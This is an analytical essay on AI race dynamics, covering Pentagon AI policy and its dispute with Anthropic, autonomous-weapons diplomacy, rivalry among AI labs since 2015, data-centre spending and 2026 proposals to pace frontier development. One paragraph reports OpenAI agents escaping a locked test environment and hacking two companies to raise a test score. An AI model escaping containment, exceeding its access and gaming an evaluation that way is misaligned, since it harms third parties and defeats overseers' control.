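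Hegseth also weakened the checks on new systems. He listed testing, certification and security approval among possible "blockers", and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet every month and could waive any requirement not set by law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though Hegseth did not mention the directive. Anyone who refused a data request from the department's AI office would have to justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that made little use of AI could lose funding.

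He ordered officials to measure how quickly they deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions. None of these measures counts accidents or errors, so an officer who quickly fields a faulty system could score well on them for a while.

Hegseth had some reason to be impatient. Hicks and Sherman write that just confirming what the armed forces need and choosing equipment to meet that need can take one or two years. They shortened the process by doing the checks at the same time. The officials concerned settled matters on one secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office for weeks. Replicator is therefore evidence that the Pentagon can speed up approvals without dropping them. Hegseth's supporters could reply that Replicator still delivered only hundreds of systems when it had promised thousands, but some of that delay came from Congress passing budgets late,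 which a board that waives tests cannot prevent.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The order about contracts became part of a dispute with Anthropic, which did not want the armed forces to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth had written that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under that rule, Congress and the courts, rather than suppliers, would set the limits on military AI.

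The argument for this rule does not depend on having a rival, since a government may reasonably object, even in peacetime, to a company deciding how its military fights. Anthropic could answer that the law barely covers weapons that did not exist when legislators wrote it, and that a company knows better than its customers where its models fail. The supposed race makes the government's case more urgent, because a company's refusal then seems to help the enemy.

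*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes the Pentagon's attempt to do without Anthropic. In mid-July 2026, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove the company's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the Air Force told them they could ignore the instruction for now.

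The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it. Officials were also testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". These arguments may explain why the Air Force backed down, but it may also have found that contractors could not replace the software in six weeks.

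Hegseth's strategy required the newest models and also required that models come without limits set by their suppliers. These demands conflicted once Anthropic, which had one of the strongest models, refused to drop its limits. Officials could then use the belief in a race to argue either for punishing Anthropic, because its limits might slow the armed forces down, or for keeping it as a supplier, because losing its Mythos model might slow them down more.

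"Unilateral disarmament" was an exaggeration. The Pentagon could still use other companies' models, and one official said it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. American experts thought China was up to six months behind. Still, if Mythos was much better than its competitors at finding software flaws, the NSA had a practical reason to keep it, regardless of who was ahead.

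### Rules for weapons that may not exist

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva in 2014. Bareis found that they could not agree on whether such weapons existed. The United States defined them very broadly and China very narrowly. In 2018 Germany called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness "an indispensable attribute" of an autonomous weapon, though no weapon had self-awareness. Russia complained the same year of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because no autonomous weapons were in operation and nobody agreed on what they were.

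Bareis attributes the confusion partly to officials who did not understand AI and partly to governments pursuing their own interests. These two causes are hard to tell apart. For example, the German definition reads like science fiction, but a ban based on it would also have left every country free to build any weapon it could actually make.

Popular culture may have contributed too. Bareis argues that it shapes how officials understand AI, and American officials have borrowed from it openly. Sherman suggested the name Replicator because it reminded him of the machines in *Star Trek* that produce objects on demand. Such a name can make an ordinary drone sound more advanced, though it does not make the programme unrealistic.

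While it is uncertain whether autonomous weapons exist, a government can argue that it must build them because an enemy might, and also that it is too early to regulate them because nobody has built one. The Congressional Research Service made a version of the first argument in 2020, when it suggested that the United States might have to build them. A government can make both arguments without evidence about what any country is building, and so arm without accepting any limits.

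In 2023, governments meeting in Geneva asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and either could block them because the group works by consensus.

### What officials had seen

Much of the demand for cheap drones comes from seeing them used in war. By the time of Hicks's announcement, Ukraine was using perhaps 10,000 cheap drones and similar systems a month against a larger Russian army. The Cipher Brief quotes Hicks as saying, "We've seen in Ukraine what low-cost, attritable systems can do." Hicks and Sherman write that Ukraine, Russia and Iran now each make tens of thousands a month. They add that the Chinese company DJI had almost cornered the commercial market for small drones, which made the American armed forces worry about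 Chinese parts. The Pentagon would have had good reasons to buy drones even without talk of an AI race.

Other claims behind its plans have much less support.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| China has more ships, missiles and people | Observation |
| Cheap drones help a smaller army resist a larger one | Observation, mainly in Ukraine |
| Thousands of autonomous systems would offset China's numbers in the Pacific | A forecast, which American commanders are testing in exercises |
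| China may soon have a model as capable as Mythos | An estimate of how far behind Chinese developers are |
| Military AI is a race that the fastest side will win | An assumption |
| Autonomous weapons will become self-aware | Imagination |

The forecast about the Pacific goes well beyond what happened in Ukraine. Drones in Ukraine mostly fly short distances over land, while those in a war over Taiwan might have to cross hundreds of miles of sea in bad weather. The Congressional Research Service also notes that swarms, in which drones coordinate to carry out a mission, would probably need better AI or communications. Officials who say that Ukraine proved the value of autonomous warfare are partly describing machines that were not used there.

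The best evidence of whether China is racing to build autonomous weapons would be how many it has bought. Its swarm tests, and the exercise in which one side used AI to help find enemy artillery, show that it is working on such weapons but not how many it has bought. The Pentagon's public case for Replicator relied on China's ships, missiles and people, not on its purchases of autonomous weapons.

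The war in Ukraine is a good reason to spend money on cheap drones and replace them quickly, but it does not justify waiving tests that might show a weapon does not work. Hegseth's argument for accepting more risk depends on the assumption that speed decides the outcome. The Chinese exercise suggests otherwise, because decoys fooled the side that used AI.

It is too early to know whether Hegseth's strategy has made China move faster, but there is one sign that China may be responding with interest in talks. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, thinks Chinese officials have recognized that the United States is ahead in AI. He says they "appear more interested" in talks about AI than in talks about nuclear weapons or missile defence. Even if China wants talks because it is behind, it may also be building as fast as it can.

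## The race among AI companies, 2015–2026

The companies whose models the Pentagon wants are also racing one another. Their founders' reasons for racing are easier to study than most governments' because a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has made years of private emails public.

### Someone other than Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing the technology. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Google was already a real competitor, having bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

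Musk rejected a funding figure of $100 million for OpenAI's launch announcement "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff, and suggested raising everyone's pay at once. Greg Brockman later wrote that OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding employee's salary the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. The emails don't show whether DeepMind made offers to everyone, though Brockman mentions a large offer from Google to Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research.

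In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which is close to Robert McNamara's rule of planning for the worst plausible case. Three days later he told Brockman to offer recruits more money, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

Later emails, which OpenAI (2024) published to answer Musk's lawsuit, show that the same comparison pushed the company to seek investors. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in December that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI set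 up a for-profit arm in March 2019.

These documents are better evidence of the fear of Google than many public claims about rivals are, because they were private and written before the decisions that the fear was supposed to justify. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and its founders had other motives. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions. They also told him they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they now feared Musk might create one too.

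### How each newcomer alarmed the others

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides their reasoning into two claims. The first is that powerful AI was coming whether or not safety-minded developers worked at the frontier, so they should work there. The second is that by competing on safety, they would push their rivals to improve on it too. The first claim starts from the same premise as Altman's email.

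Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also gives a technical reason for working at the frontier. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some methods of making AI safe work only on large models, so researchers far behind the frontier might study the wrong problems. Anthropic also warns that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI they cannot trust.

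In spring 2022, Anthropic trained its first Claude model and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released widely. In November, according to Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* (2023), rumours spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

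*The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed.

This comes close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. The rumour that Anthropic had a chatbot was true, but anyone who inferred that Anthropic was about to release it seems to have been wrong. By acting on the rumour, OpenAI removed Anthropic's stated reason for waiting. However, Anthropic needed customers and might have released Claude in 2023 anyway. It also described its earlier restraint only days before launching Claude, when it had an interest in looking careful.

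Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a competitor called xAI in March 2023. In December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model.

Amodei accepts part of the blame for this pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to do the same.

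Amodei's evidence that responsible practices spread to rivals comes from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that almost every time a few recruits have done this, those companies have become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the account comes from the person whose strategy it supports, and it covers only practices that rivals could copy without slowing down.

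### From expectation to capital spending

The table shows capital spending, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, by three of the largest technology companies. The figures come from the companies' results, and those for 2026 are plans they announced in January and February of that year. The table omits Microsoft, which spends on a similar scale, because its financial year ends in June.

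| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | about 130 | about 200 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 |

The total fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses. Over the next two years it rose from about $113 billion to nearly $300 billion. Fear of being left behind was most visible in the winter of 2022–23, but most of the spending came later, once customers were paying for AI. The timing suggests that customer demand, and not only rivalry, drove the spending.

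Executives have nevertheless defended the spending as insurance. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher. Both were making the earlier model's threshold argument, in which a bad enough outcome from holding back justifies racing even if that outcome is unlikely.

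The argument is stronger for Alphabet and Meta than for their smaller rivals, because they earn huge profits from advertising and can use spare data centres for other products. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, the host pressed Amodei on whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given that he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei answered that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that came a year late.

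Smaller companies therefore depend on persuading investors, and forecasts of AGI help them do so. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This is unusually direct evidence that expectations of AGI attract money, although Brockman was also trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI could raise funds without him.

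In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a theory of why such forecasts remain persuasive. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise in the present and it never clearly fails, unlike ordinary hype about a product that soon succeeds or disappoints. This kind of promise suits venture capitalists, who fund many risky companies in the hope that a few will pay off enormously, because they can profit from it while it is still unproved. The paper's examples include Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 and Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres.

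The theory explains why vagueness is useful. A company that never defines AGI can announce it early or postpone it, and backers with different hopes can all invest. But the evidence consists of public statements and documents, which cannot show what investors would have done without the talk of AGI. Many of the forecasts also had dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and anyone can check that soon. The weakest part of the theory is its premise that AGI is not technically feasible and that the promises have little tangible progress behind them.

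### What has come true and what has not

AI companies are racing because they expect AI to become extremely capable and expect their competitors not to stop. The evidence for these two expectations is very different.

The first has largely come true. In 2017 Sutskever predicted that within three years chatbots would be convincing, and AI would consistently win programming contests and prove a long-standing theorem. Convincing chatbots instead took five years, an OpenAI system beat every human team at the top university programming contest in 2025, and AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved", but it still isn't.

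METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR has found that it keeps doubling within months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise of AGI has had no basis.

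It is unclear whether AI will earn back what companies are spending on it. According to Dubach, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold each year, from nothing to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion in three years. The three companies in the table planned to spend around fifty times that in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic is only one developer and the three companies will use much of what they build for their own products. The spending could still pay off, but nobody has shown that sales can keep growing that fast.

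The expectation that rivals will continue is harder to test, because nobody has seen how the leading companies would behave if they believed the others would stop. In 2022 Anthropic and Google both held back chatbots when no competitor had a popular one, which suggests that restraint was possible. Each company now expects the others to continue and can cite their data centres as evidence, but those data centres exist partly because their owners have the same expectation.

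If the companies are in a stag hunt, reassurance about their rivals' intentions could be enough to slow them down, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need enforceable rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and events that year began to test which description is right.

### The calls to slow down

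On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training and Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to do so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI itself endorsed the effort, but wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point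 in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

In September Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's but was more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call.

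At the end of November Amodei outlined a law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Meanwhile, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days and delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

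Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some force, because large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones, and a slowdown would suit whoever was ahead. But Amodei also took two positions that a company seeking only protection would have little reason to take. He opposed a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

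Others thought he had asked for too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likened the 14-day wait to slowing the car from 90 km/h to 85.

Two groups estimated how much time the measures would buy.

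| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Delays full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks | Delays superintelligence by 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months | Delays superintelligence by 126 days |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Delays dangerous capabilities by 2–3 days | |

The estimates come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project. The estimated effect is small because researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year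 or two would greatly reduce the danger, but his waiting period would add only a fraction of that time.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, challenged the premise on which Anthropic was founded. In October he urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If they left, the companies would lose talent and some legitimacy. But the remaining employees would care less about safety on average, and the competition for recruits that Amodei relies on would weaken. Which effect is larger depends on how many people leave and whether the companies can replace them, which may become easier as AI does a growing share of the research.

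### What would make a promise believable

Past behaviour gives competitors reason to doubt such promises. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In March 2023, the month he started xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes an accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then released models that did. An impression is weaker than a promise, but competitors would still consider the accusation when deciding whether to trust Anthropic.

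Public support from chief executives is also weak evidence of what they will do. Like the aggressive governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a company that intended to keep racing would have a reason to sound friendly. A promise is more convincing when the company gives something up to make it. Anthropic does lose some progress by delaying its training run, but Lifland's estimate suggests that the loss is small. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the company to fall far behind.

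Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but proposes a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90. The difference may indicate how much Anthropic shortens its wait because it expects competitors to keep racing. Anthropic could provide better evidence by saying how long it would wait if its main competitors agreed to do the same.

Competitors must also be able to see whether a company keeps its word. They can watch each other release products, but they cannot see whether a company is secretly using a new model for its own research. Amodei therefore considers evaluators embedded in companies the key to any agreement, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would need the power to report violations, and a company that had invited them voluntarily could ask them to leave. Partial monitoring might backfire, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

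The rule needs a clear definition of which models it covers. Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and a company could avoid such a rule by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement.

A law could solve several of these problems at once. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support. If a regulator could punish any company that did not slow down, the others would not have to trust its intentions. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted or introduced three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The White House had also given developers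 until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei thinks chip controls and the American lead allow some caution. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.
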